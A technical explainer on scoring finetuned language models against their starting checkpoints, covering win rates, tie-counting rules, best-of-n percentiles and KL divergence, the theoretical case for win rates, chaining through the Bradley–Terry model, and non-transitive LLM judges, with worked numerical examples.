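# Measuring finetuned models against their own starting point: what relative capability scores show and hide

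## What does it mean to score a finetuned model against its starting point?

A relative capability score measures how well a language model performs compared with another model, usually an earlier version of itself. Researchers use these scores to report the effects of a round of training. They may report that the new model's answers beat the old model's in 57% of comparisons, that accuracy on a test rose by six points, or that ability did not drop. An absolute score measures a model's performance on a fixed task scale, such as the share of problems solved, without comparing it to another model.

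A developer first pretrains a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers who work with language models, explains that the resulting model continues text but does not follow instructions. Finetuning is further training after pretraining. In supervised finetuning, the developer keeps the next-token objective but trains on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer trains the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Other finetuning runs reward correct answers in mathematics or train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

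A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. The starting model is the checkpoint from which a finetuning run began, and the training intervention is the finetuning whose effect someone wants to measure. What both terms refer to depends on the run. For example, the model produced by supervised finetuning is also the starting model for the RLHF that follows, so a claim of improvement "over the starting model" is hard to interpret without knowing which stage it covers.

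To measure the effect of finetuning, researchers mostly use benchmarks and judges. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for instance multiple-choice questions with an answer key, and it gives an absolute score. Many tasks have no answer key, such as summarizing a forum post, where many different summaries can be good. For these tasks, a judge, either a person or another language model, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks its answer, and the model it is compared with is called the anchor. The anchor may or may not be the starting model. A win rate is already relative to the anchor, but a benchmark score becomes relative only when researchers subtract another model's score from it or divide it by that score.

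### The scores, and one example through all of them

Let s₀ be the starting model's score on a test, s₁ the finetuned model's score, and M the best possible score. In an example test of 1,000 questions, each marked right or wrong, the starting model answers 600 correctly and the finetuned model 660. Training changed 100 answers from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. Both models are right on 560 questions and wrong on 300.

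| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | s₁ − s₀ | +6 points |
| Capability retained | s₁ / s₀ | 110% |
| Headroom closed | (s₁ − s₀) / (M − s₀) | 15% |
| Win rate, ties as half | share won + ½ × share tied | 53% |
| Check for a drop | s₀ − s₁ no larger than a chosen tolerance | pass |

Headroom closed is the share of the starting model's 40-point shortfall that training recovered, which is 6 out of 40, or 15%. The win rate here is based on which model answers each question correctly. The finetuned model wins 100 questions, loses 40 and ties on 860, and each tie counts as half a win, so its win rate is 10% plus half of 86%, or 53%. An unchanged model would show a difference of 0 points, 100% retained, 0% of headroom closed and a win rate of 50%. These baselines help readers interpret a paper that reports only one of the figures.

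The check for a drop gives a pass or fail rather than the size of the change. Safety researchers in particular often want to know only that their training didn't harm the model's abilities, so they pass the model if its score fell by less than some tolerance. Another common version passes the model if a statistical test finds no significant fall. Here the score rose, so the model passes either way.

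All five results describe the same 1,000 pairs of answers, but they leave different impressions. "110% of the original" sounds like a solid gain, while "53%" sounds like a coin toss. No single numerical score is enough to work out that the model started at 60%, but two together are, because if six points are a tenth of the starting score, that score must be 60. The 40 questions that the model lost cannot be recovered from the numbers. A run that gained 60 questions and lost none would produce the same table, including the 53%, because it would win on 6% of questions and tie on 94%.

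### Where the practice came from

The simplest argument for scoring a finetuned model against its starting point is sound, and it follows the logic of a controlled experiment. Models from different developers differ in size, architecture, pretraining data and much else, and any of these could explain a gap between their scores. A finetuned model and its starting model share all of them, so if researchers test both in the same way, any difference in their scores comes from the training intervention, up to measurement noise.

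Win rates entered this kind of work through text summarisation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) finetuned pretrained models on Reddit posts and the summaries that the posters had written. They then collected human comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and ran reinforcement learning against it with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The supervised model supplied the first summaries for people to compare, served as the starting point for both the reward model and the final model, and was the baseline in the evaluation. The training objective also included a penalty that grew as the new model's outputs became less probable under the supervised one. The starting model was therefore already available at evaluation, which surely encouraged the habit of using it as the baseline.

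Stiennon and colleagues' headline win rates, however, compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. People preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. Neither figure is a win rate against a starting model, and the larger supervised model was not the smaller model's starting point. People also rated summaries on a seven-point scale. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback earned the top overall mark for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size. These are absolute scores, and the difference between them is 25 percentage points.

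The anchor became a model in the evaluation of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) finetuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then applied PPO against a reward model, at three sizes up to 175 billion parameters. For each model, they computed how often people preferred its outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. They chose that anchor because its performance was "near the middle of the pack", and an anchor that loses to everything or beats everything makes it hard to distinguish between the models compared with it. This reason was practical and unrelated to isolating the effect of training. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against the anchor, which reflects what the PPO stage added to a supervised model. The largest InstructGPT also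 won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3 without finetuning, a figure that includes the effect of both training stages.

Ouyang and colleagues also made the controlled-experiment argument, writing that InstructGPT and GPT-3 have the same architecture and "differ only by the fact that InstructGPT is fine-tuned". This is true only for pairs of equal size, and the sentence follows a comparison between a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The same experiments showed why a win rate should be accompanied by a check for lost capabilities. People preferred the new model's answers, but its scores fell on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The paper calls this drop an "alignment tax". Mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced the drop, and the model kept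 its lead in human preference.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The experiments used GPT-4 in place of most of the human judges. On the Reddit summaries, DPO won about 61% of comparisons with the human-written references and PPO about 57%, each at its best sampling setting. The comparison was again with human text, but both methods had finetuned the same supervised model, so the four-point gap cannot come from a better starting point. A smaller study compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human judges. On pairs of DPO and PPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its prompt, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. This is decent support for using GPT-4 in place of human judges on this task, although about a third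 of individual verdicts were open to dispute, whether they came from GPT-4 or a person.

### What happens to the ties

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports a simple head-to-head comparison between a finetuned model and the supervised model it started from. The researchers trained the model with their own variant of PPO and had annotators compare its answers with the supervised model's. On English helpfulness prompts, annotators preferred the trained model 44% of the time and the supervised model 30% of the time, with 26% ties. On prompts meant to elicit harmful content, they preferred the trained model 62% of the time and the supervised model 5% of the time, with 33% ties.

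The win rate depends on how ties are counted, and the choice matters more than one might expect. The table shows the win rate under three rules for counting ties, for both results and the 60-to-66 example.

| Rule for ties | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 60-to-66 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, but kept in the total | 44% | 62% | 10% |
| Half credit | 57% | 78.5% | 53% |
| Left out of the total | 59% | 93% | 71% |

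The model that scored 44% won clearly more often than it lost, but a reader who takes 44% for an ordinary win rate will conclude that the training made it less helpful. Counting each tie as half a win avoids this, because two equally good models then score 50% however often they tie. Leaving ties out also puts equal models at 50%, but it discards most of the comparisons when most are ties. The 71% in the last column, for example, comes from only 140 of the 1,000 questions. The score also depends on how readily the judge calls a tie. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, it called more ties than people did on the harmlessness prompts, which is enough to shift a win rate even if no verdict reverses.

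Papers still differ in how they count ties. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which compares the software harnesses that run language models as agents, gives ties half credit. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) keeps ties in the total and separately counts cases in which both answers fail. In that paper, a model trained on curated examples won 51.3% of judgments against 14.4% for the baseline, with 19.8% ties and 14.4% "both fail". If ties and "both fail" cases each received half credit, the model would score 68.4%. The separate category is useful because a single figure for ties merges questions that both models got right with questions that both got wrong. In the 60-to-66 example, these make up 560 and 300 of the 860 ties. Papers that print wins, losses and ties in full, which takes one extra column, let readers apply any of these rules.

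### The practice today

Developers now report relative scores stage by stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after pretraining, ends with a round of RLHF and reports the change from the checkpoint at which that round began. The score is a win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult prompts on which a language model judges each answer against one from a fixed comparison model. That comparison model is not the starting checkpoint, so the reported change is a difference between two win rates. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, says that preference tuning brings gains beyond the initial supervised model. It then runs the same reinforcement learning from the supervised checkpoint and from the preference-tuned one, and finds that starting from the preference-tuned checkpoint works better. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment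 Gets Stronger* (2026) keeps to the older form, giving GPT-4 win rates against a supervised baseline on three datasets. In theoretical work, *Preference learning made easy* (2025) derives the win-rate improvement over the original model that different training objectives should produce.

Percentage improvements appear mostly in smaller studies. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) finetuned OPT-350M, a small open model, and reported a 154.55% improvement in helpfulness after supervised finetuning. The finetuned model's helpfulness rate was 56%, so the base model's must have been 22%. The percentage improvement is large because the base model scored low, and the gain was 34 percentage points.

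How large should a win rate over the supervised model be before anyone takes notice? Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, offers a rule of thumb: above 55% is a meaningful improvement and above 65% a strong one. The recommended test uses at least 500 varied prompts and a language model as a blind judge, with each pair shown in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer in a given position. Roitman pairs this with benchmarks of knowledge, code and mathematics, and treats any drop of more than 2% as concerning. (Two percent of what, one might ask. From a score of 60, a fall of two points leads to 58, and a fall of 2 percent leads to 58.8.)

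The 55% threshold has some statistical basis. If two equally good models were compared on 500 prompts with no ties, the win rate would fall within about 4.4 points of 50% in 95% of cases, so 55% is just outside the range chance would usually produce. The 65% threshold is more arbitrary and corresponds to nearly two wins for every loss.

Both thresholds depend on how ties are counted and on the kind of task. The helpfulness result of Zheng and colleagues is meaningful at 57% under one tie rule and a failure at 44% under another. The model that went from 60% to 66% on the test has a win rate of 53%, below the 55% threshold, although few researchers would call a six-point gain on a benchmark meaningless. When a tie counts as half a win, each point gained on a right-or-wrong test adds only half a point to the win rate, so that model would have needed to score 70% on the test to reach a 55% win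 rate and 90% to reach 65%. These thresholds suit open-ended prompts on which the judge seldom calls a tie.

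## What does a win rate against the starting model measure?

Comparing a finetuned model with its starting model isolates the effect of training, which is why *MixDPO* (2026), a paper on a preference training method, compares its models with a supervised baseline. The win rate then measures improvement in an odd unit, the average percentile of the new answers among the answers the starting model would have given.

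### An average percentile

Suppose that a judge ranks all the answers to a prompt consistently. Each answer then has a reward, a number that is higher for better answers, and the judge always prefers the answer with the higher reward. Take one answer y from the finetuned model and compare it with a very large number of the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The percentile of y is the share of those answers that it beats, plus half the share that it ties with:

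C(y) = P(starting answer has a lower reward than y) + ½ × P(starting answer has the same reward as y)

C(y) is also the win rate of y against a random answer from the starting model. The finetuned model can give different answers to the same prompt, so its win rate on that prompt is the average of C(y) over its answers. Averaging over prompts gives the overall win rate. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this identity for any pair of models.

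The table works through a prompt with only three possible answers.

| Answer | Starting model gives it | Finetuned model gives it | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 20% | 30 |
| Decent | 30% | 50% | 75 |
| Excellent | 10% | 30% | 95 |

A decent answer beats the 60% of the starting model's answers that are poor and ties with the 30% that are decent, so its percentile is 60 + 15 = 75. The finetuned model's win rate is 0.2 × 30 + 0.5 × 75 + 0.3 × 95, or 72%. The same sum with the starting model's own percentages gives 50%, as expected when a model is compared with itself.

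The calculation used only the order of the rewards, not their sizes. The win rate would still be 72% if the excellent answer were ten times better, or if all three answers were terrible and the "excellent" one were only the best of them.

Comparisons show which of two answers is better but not by how much, so many different reward scales fit the same set of verdicts. The choice of scale changes the average reward but not the win rate. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives this as a reason to use win rates.

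Averaging also hides the spread of the percentiles. A model whose answers are always at the 70th percentile has a win rate of 70%, and so does a model whose answers are at the 40th percentile half the time and at the 100th the other half. If a user samples four answers and keeps the best, the first model's best answer is still at the 70th percentile, but the second's averages about the 96th. *InfAlign* (2024) addresses this problem with a method that scores several of the starting model's answers to each prompt, works out where a new answer would rank among them, and uses a transformed version of that rank as the training reward. In its experiments, the transformations that are optimal for an ordinary win rate were not the best for a win rate under best-of-4 sampling.

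### What the starting model could do with more tries

The identity makes it easy to work out the win rate of best-of-n sampling, a very simple way to improve on the starting model. The starting model generates n answers to a prompt, and a reward function selects the best one. The win rate is how often that answer beats a single fresh answer from the same model. This method involves no finetuning, although developers do finetune models to imitate the selected answers.

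Assume for now that no two answers tie. The percentile of a random answer from the starting model is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, because by definition 10% of answers are in the bottom tenth, 10% in the next tenth, and so on. The best of n answers has a percentile below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The corresponding density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average is

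∫₀¹ u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n+1).

Beirami and colleagues also use a shortcut as their intuition. If we draw n + 1 answers from the starting model and give n to the best-of-n side and one to the other side, each answer is equally likely to be the best. The best-of-n side therefore has the best answer with probability n/(n + 1).

Gui and colleagues pair this win rate with a measure of how far best-of-n sampling moves the model's behaviour from where it began. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares how probable each answer is under the new distribution and under the old one. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Best-of-n sampling makes an answer at percentile u more or less probable by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹, whose logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. Under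 best-of-n sampling log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms throughout.

| Answers sampled (n) | Win rate against one answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |

Neither formula depends on how good the starting model is. Best-of-4 sampling has a win rate of 80% whether the starting model writes barely readable summaries or superb ones. A reader who knows only that a finetuned model won 80% of comparisons with its starting model can therefore infer that its answers rank about as high among the starting model's answers as the best of four samples would, but not whether those answers are any good.

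Solving the formula for n gives n = w/(1 − w), which roughly converts any win rate w into a number of tries by the starting model. Roitman's threshold for a strong improvement, 65%, corresponds to about 1.9 tries, slightly less than the starting model would gain by writing two answers and letting the judge choose. InstructGPT's 85% against GPT-3 corresponds to approximately five to six tries, though the conversion is less exact here because the human judges did not all rank the answers alike. Such gains are still useful, because a model that produces best-of-four quality in one attempt saves its users three attempts on every prompt.

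Gui and colleagues derive the highest possible win rate at each level of KL divergence from the starting model and find that best-of-n sampling comes within one percentage point of it. Other methods need a larger divergence to reach the same win rate. Beirami and colleagues analyse a method in which the model keeps generating answers until one passes a reward threshold. If a share q of the starting model's answers pass, the win rate is 1 − q/2 and the divergence is log(1/q). An 80% win rate therefore requires q = 0.4 and a divergence of 0.92, compared with 0.64 for best-of-n.

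Models with similar win rates against the starting model can differ in how much else about them has changed. Gui and colleagues tested this by finetuning Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on dialogues and on Reddit summaries, with an existing reward model as the judge. Their own method trains a model to imitate best-of-n answers. DPO and a related method called IPO could match its win rates, but only at settings that changed the model much more. At some of those settings the average answer was nearly twice as long. In one example, the researchers asked models with overall win rates of about 85% for a list of dirty words. The model trained to imitate best-of-n answers declined in one short sentence, while the IPO model wrote a paragraph about why people find some words offensive. Even the estimated KL divergence was a poor guide to changes in length.

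### How many points is an 80% win rate worth?

A percentile turns into points only when one knows how widely the starting model's answers vary. Say that people grade answers on a 100-point scale, that each model's grades on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that training raises the average grade by d points. A comparison draws one answer from each model independently. The difference between the two grades then has mean d and standard deviation σ√2, and the new model wins with probability

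Φ(d / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For a gain of 6 points, the win rate is about 80% if σ is 5 and about 61% if σ is 15. With σ at 15, training would have to add about 18 points to reach 80%. The formula doesn't include the starting average, so a model that went from 20 to 26 has the same win rate as one that went from 85 to 91. Best-of-4 sampling wins 80% of the time whatever σ is, but its gain in points depends on σ. If grades are normally distributed, the best of four answers is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 5 points when σ is 5 and about 15 when σ is 15.

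The relevant spread is among answers to the same prompt. Both models answer the same prompt in each comparison, so differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. Researchers can change the spread among answers without training by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time. If training improved each of those answers by one point and the judge could detect the improvement, the win rate would be 100%.

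The spread of the starting model's answers also limits how much some kinds of training can achieve. In *Preference learning made easy*, Lily Zhang and Rajesh Ranganath analyse a simple recipe: sample two answers from the starting model, ask a judge which is better, and finetune the model on the winners. If the finetuning succeeds perfectly, the new model's win rate over the old one is

0.5 + 2 × Var[C(y)],

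where the variance is over the starting model's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts, and C(y) is again the chance that an answer beats a random one from the starting model. A model whose answers are all equally good has zero variance, so this recipe leaves it at 50%. With a consistent judge and no ties, C(y) is uniform between 0 and 1 and has a variance of 1/12, which gives 66.7%. This is the best-of-2 figure, as it ought to be, since training on the winners of pairs is training on the best of two.

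A low win rate might therefore mean that the training was poor, that the starting model's answers were too similar to give this recipe much to select from, or that the optimisation failed. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B in many ways and found that supervised finetuning on preferred answers performed about as well as theory predicted, but RLHF fell well short. On one set of dialogues, 36 variants of reinforcement learning from the same starting model ended with win rates between 34% and 70%. Better-optimised runs tended to win more, and no objective was reliably better than the others.

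### The ceiling

How good the starting model is begins to matter when answers tie, because an answer cannot beat one that is already perfect.

Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that are perfect. A flawless finetuned model beats the other 1 − p and ties with p, so its win rate is

(1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

If half of the starting answers are perfect, a flawless model wins 75%. If 90% are perfect, it wins 55%, and by Roitman's rule of thumb, eliminating every error would be right at the edge of a meaningful improvement. The earlier model that went from 60% to 66% on a test could win at most 70%. Its 53% win rate is 3 of the 20 points available above 50%, or 15%, which is also the share of its headroom that it closed on the test.

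The ceiling makes successive rounds of training look less productive. Suppose one round raises a model's accuracy on a right-or-wrong test from 60% to 80%, and the next raises it to 90%. Each round halves the errors, but the win rate against the model that the round started from is 60% for the first round and 55% for the second.

Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. If a tie counts as half a win, the good output's percentile is 75 and the bad output's is 25. Best-of-n sampling returns the good output unless all n tries are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Best-of-4 sampling therefore wins about 72% of the time, while the formula n/(n+1) gives 80%, and no number of tries raises the win rate above 75%. The divergence formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, keeps growing with n, but the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or about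 0.69, because sampling can at most return the good output every time. For this reason Beirami and colleagues treat both formulas as upper bounds. They also show that as n grows, the win rate approaches 100% minus half the probability of the starting model's best output.

Gui and colleagues argue that ties hardly matter in practice, because a language model can write an enormous number of different answers to a prompt, each very improbable, so the exact win rate is almost the same as n/(n+1). Their argument is convincing for open-ended writing, but it assumes that the reward function gives every answer a different reward. On a mathematics problem, a model can write a million differently worded correct solutions, and they all tie if the judge scores only correctness. The effect of ties depends on the total probability of all the answers that share the top reward, which can be 90% on an easy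 test.

Votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers, fit this pattern. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The effect is modest and appears mainly at the ends of the scale, since most of the other ratings made no significant difference.

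Judges can also create ties by grading coarsely. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines language models that score candidate answers one at a time. With 20 possible scores, 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt received identical scores. In a separate comparison on 7,000 pairs, scoring the answers one by one produced ties in 59.8% of cases, while asking the judge directly which answer was better produced ties in 3.9%. The paper is about choosing between answers, but ties also affect win rates. If a finetuned model wins 70% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, and ties count as half wins, its win rate would be 58% when 59.8% of comparisons are ties and 69% when 3.9% are.

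### Small wins and large losses

The percentile has a floor as well as a ceiling. An answer worse than anything the starting model would write has a percentile of zero, whether it is slightly or catastrophically worse, so a win rate can rise while a model becomes less useful.

Suppose a model is scored on 100 prompts using a 100-point scale. After training, its answers are 1 point better on 90 prompts and 50 points worse on the other 10. Its win rate is 90%, but its average quality has fallen by 4.1 points. This could happen if the model phrases most of its medical advice a little more clearly but gets the dosage wrong in the rest. Conversely, a model that is 1 point worse on 60 prompts and 30 points better on 40 has a win rate of 40%, although its average has risen by 11.4 points.

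Some evaluations collect the size of each win but leave it out of the score. *Sage* (2026), a system that translates informal mathematics into the formal language Lean, has a judge compare two translations on a five-step scale from "much worse" to "much better". The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as ties. The evaluation reports the shares of wins, ties and losses, along with a win rate that excludes ties. "Much better" and "better" each count as one win. Averaging the grades, from −2 to +2, would have kept some of the information about size without requiring more judgments. The omission matters less here because the main score in *Sage* is absolute. It measures whether the formal statement is valid Lean and a judge accepts its meaning.

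Gui and colleagues accept this limit. They write that a win rate is not appropriate when rewards have an absolute scale, since "a small win and a large win should mean different things". They consider it a natural choice when rewards come purely from binary preferences, though in 2024 they left open whether it could be proved the best.

### The case for win rates

Zhang and Ranganath gave such a proof the following year, and it is the best argument for win rates so far. They ask what an evaluation should look like if the only evidence is a set of preferences between pairs of answers, and impose two conditions.

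The condition called preference-consistency concerns the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the model and the anchor each have one fixed answer to it. The model's score must then rise with the probability that the judge prefers its answer. Without this condition, a model could get a high score by giving only answers that the judge is unlikely to prefer.

Prevalence-consistency is a rule for combining many such cases. If a model behaves like model A 30% of the time and like model B 70% of the time, its score must be 30% of A's score plus 70% of B's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of anchors, so each comparison counts in proportion to how often it would occur.

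The theorem states that an evaluation meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

average of h(probability that the judge prefers the model's answer),

where the average is over prompts, the model's answers and the anchor's answers, and h is any strictly increasing function. With h(x) = x this is the ordinary win rate. The reasoning is short when the number of possible answers is finite. Any model is a mixture of models that always give one answer, and the same is true of the anchor and the set of prompts. Prevalence-consistency therefore makes the overall score a weighted average of scores for single comparisons, and preference-consistency requires each of those to be an increasing function of the judge's preference.

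The theorem rules out some measures that researchers use. One, ranking accuracy, is the share of pairs in a fixed dataset for which the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer. A model can score well on pairs of answers it would almost never write, so ranking accuracy violates prevalence-consistency. Zhang and Ranganath cite earlier evidence that it correlates little with win rates.

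Other theoretical work takes a similar approach. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) judges a reward model by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two answers is better. If only one of the two rewards gives a tie, that counts as half a disagreement. The paper argues against the more usual squared error because it is unnatural to assume that the reward's numerical error is small when the data contain only comparisons.

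The theorem establishes less than the phrase "only a form of win rate" might suggest. The function h is free, so one score that satisfies the theorem can show that training helped while another shows that it did harm. Suppose a judge prefers the finetuned model's answer with probability 60% on nine prompts out of ten and with probability 1% on the tenth. The ordinary win rate is 54.1%, a small improvement. If h is instead the logit, the logarithm of the odds, the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Zero would mean no change, so by this measure the training did harm.

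The Bradley–Terry model, a common assumption in RLHF, treats the probability of preferring one answer to another as a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Under this assumption, the logit version equals the difference in average reward between the finetuned model and the anchor, so it reflects the size of each win. It can do so only because the judge is sometimes unsure, and a 60% preference indicates a smaller difference than a 99% preference. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, every probability is 0 or 1, and any h that is finite at those values only rescales the ordinary win rate. This is the case in the 90-to-10 example above, so no such h would reveal the ten bad answers.

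Prevalence-consistency is also easier to accept for some reasonable purposes than for others, because it requires the score to be an average over prompts. A model's behavior on its worst 1% of prompts is not such an average, so the theorem excludes that measure by assumption. It also excludes measures for users who sample several answers and keep the best, since a mixture of two models can then be better than the average of the two.

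The theorem also leaves the choice of anchor to the evaluator. Zhang and Ranganath list the prompts and the competing models as things the user specifies, while the judge's preferences come from the environment. Any anchor gives a score that satisfies both conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the starting model. The reason to choose it is to isolate the effect of training. Different anchors can rank the same two models differently.

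Finally, Zhang and Ranganath limit their claim to what one can conclude from "preference data alone". Researchers usually have other evidence too. A mathematics problem has an answer, a program passes its tests or fails them, and a judge who can compare two answers can usually grade one as well. The theorem is no reason to discard this evidence, and much of it helps show what a percentile leaves out, such as how good the starting model was and how large the gains were. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) collects both comparisons and individual grades, using one language model as the judge. In one prompt the judge compares the trained model's answer with the supervised model's, and ties count as half a win. In another it grades a single answer on its own. Such grades are coarse and often tie, as the work on judge scores found, but their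 average over many prompts can still distinguish a model that went from 20 to 26 from one that went from 85 to 91.

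## Can win rates against different models be compared?

Suppose two papers each report that a finetuned model won 70% of comparisons with its starting model. One starting model is small and often misreads instructions, while the other already answers most prompts well. A win rate measures how highly the new answers rank among the starting model's own answers, so the two figures don't show which finetuned model is better. They also don't show which training method is better, because the same method might have scored 60% or 80% on the other starting model, whose answers may vary more or less from one attempt to the next.

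Ranking the two finetuned models requires a comparison between the two starting models and a rule for combining it with the published figures.

### Chaining win rates

The usual rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model, applied here to whole language models rather than to single answers. It gives each model a strength θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A)).

The odds that A beats B are then e^(θ_A − θ_B). Because differences in strength add, the odds multiply. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C 70% of the time, its odds are about 2.33 to 1. The odds that A beats C are the product, 3.5 to 1, which is a win rate of about 78%.

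Now take the two papers. Model A started from S, and model B started from T. Chaining gives

odds(A over B) = odds(A over S) × odds(S over T) × odds(T over B) = 7/3 × odds(S over T) × 3/7.

A and B each beat their starting models, S and T, 70% of the time, so the two results cancel and A compares with B as S compares with T. If T beats S 80% of the time, B beats A 80% of the time. Even if B's paper had reported a win rate of only 60%, B would still beat A 72% of the time. Comparing A with B therefore requires knowing how S compares with T, which neither paper measured.

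Even when that comparison is available, chaining is only an approximation, because it gives each model a single strength and ignores differences between prompts. For example, two rounds of training might each produce a model that beats its predecessor 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 50% of the time on the rest, for a win rate of 70% per round. Chaining these win rates predicts that the final model beats the original 84% of the time. The true figure is 74% if both rounds improved the same half of the prompts, and 90% if they improved different halves. The prediction is wrong in both cases even though the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly on each prompt.

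Differences in how much models' answers vary in quality can cause larger errors. Suppose two models share a starting model and both beat it 70% of the time. Model A's answers are always at the 70th percentile of the starting model's answers. Model B's are at the 60th percentile 75% of the time and at the 100th the other 25%. Chaining the win rates through the starting model predicts an even match, but A beats B in 75% of direct comparisons.

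A small change to these numbers produces a cycle. If A's answers are always at the 49th percentile, and B's are at the 45th three quarters of the time and at the 100th otherwise, then the starting model beats A 51% of the time, A beats B 75% of the time, and B beats the starting model 59% of the time. The judge here is perfectly consistent in how it ranks answers, so a cycle among models doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the judge.

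### How consistent are the judges?

Real judges add their own inconsistencies. A judge is non-transitive if it prefers A's answer to B's and B's to C's, but not A's to C's. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge normally compares each model with GPT-4-Turbo. Two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared existing answers from 20 models. The researchers ran each comparison twice in each order, averaged the probabilities the judge assigned to each verdict, and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

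They then chose one triple of models for each of four patterns of strength and counted the instructions on which the three verdicts contradicted each other. They also counted it as a contradiction if A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C.

| Triple, strongest model first | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
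| Three models far apart | 3.98% | 21.37% | 0.25% | 1.12% |
| One far ahead of two close models | 5.96% | 22.48% | 1.24% | 0.25% |
| Two close models far ahead of one | 3.98% | 22.86% | 0.99% | 1.86% |
| Three close models | 8.45% | 20.87% | 2.86% | 1.99% |

The headline rates of 4% to 8% and 21% to 23% depend heavily on the tie band. Without it, no rate exceeds 3%. A contradiction among ties is also a fairly minor problem. On a kitchen scale that registers only differences of five grams or more, one bag can match a second and the second can match a third, even though the first is measurably heavier than the third. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced many ties because the order of the answers affected its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, and averaging two opposite verdicts gives about 0.5.

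Order effects also explain most of the contradictions when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. In the triple of close models, it gave contradictory verdicts on 68 of the 805 instructions. On 217 instructions, all three of its preferences stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped, and only one of the 68 contradictions was among them. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's reasoning is non-transitive as well as its reaction to order, but in this triple only one instruction supports that. Asking the judge to reason before answering made its preferences more stable under swapping, yet the contradictions rose from 68 to 153.

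*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also traced most non-transitive verdicts to ties. Its remedy adds up the judge's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss across both orders and picks the most probable outcome. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, the full method cut inconsistency from 15.22% to 4.40%. Some of that improvement is automatic, because fewer ties mean fewer chances for contradictions involving them. The method also raised the judge's accuracy, but the accuracy measure counted a tie as wrong whenever the reference had a winner, so breaking ties at random would also have raised it.

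Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that this inconsistency does little harm to a ranking when it occurs between close competitors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts on a pair differ by the gap in strength between the competitors. Reversing a verdict therefore changes the evidence very little when the competitors are close and a lot when they are far apart.

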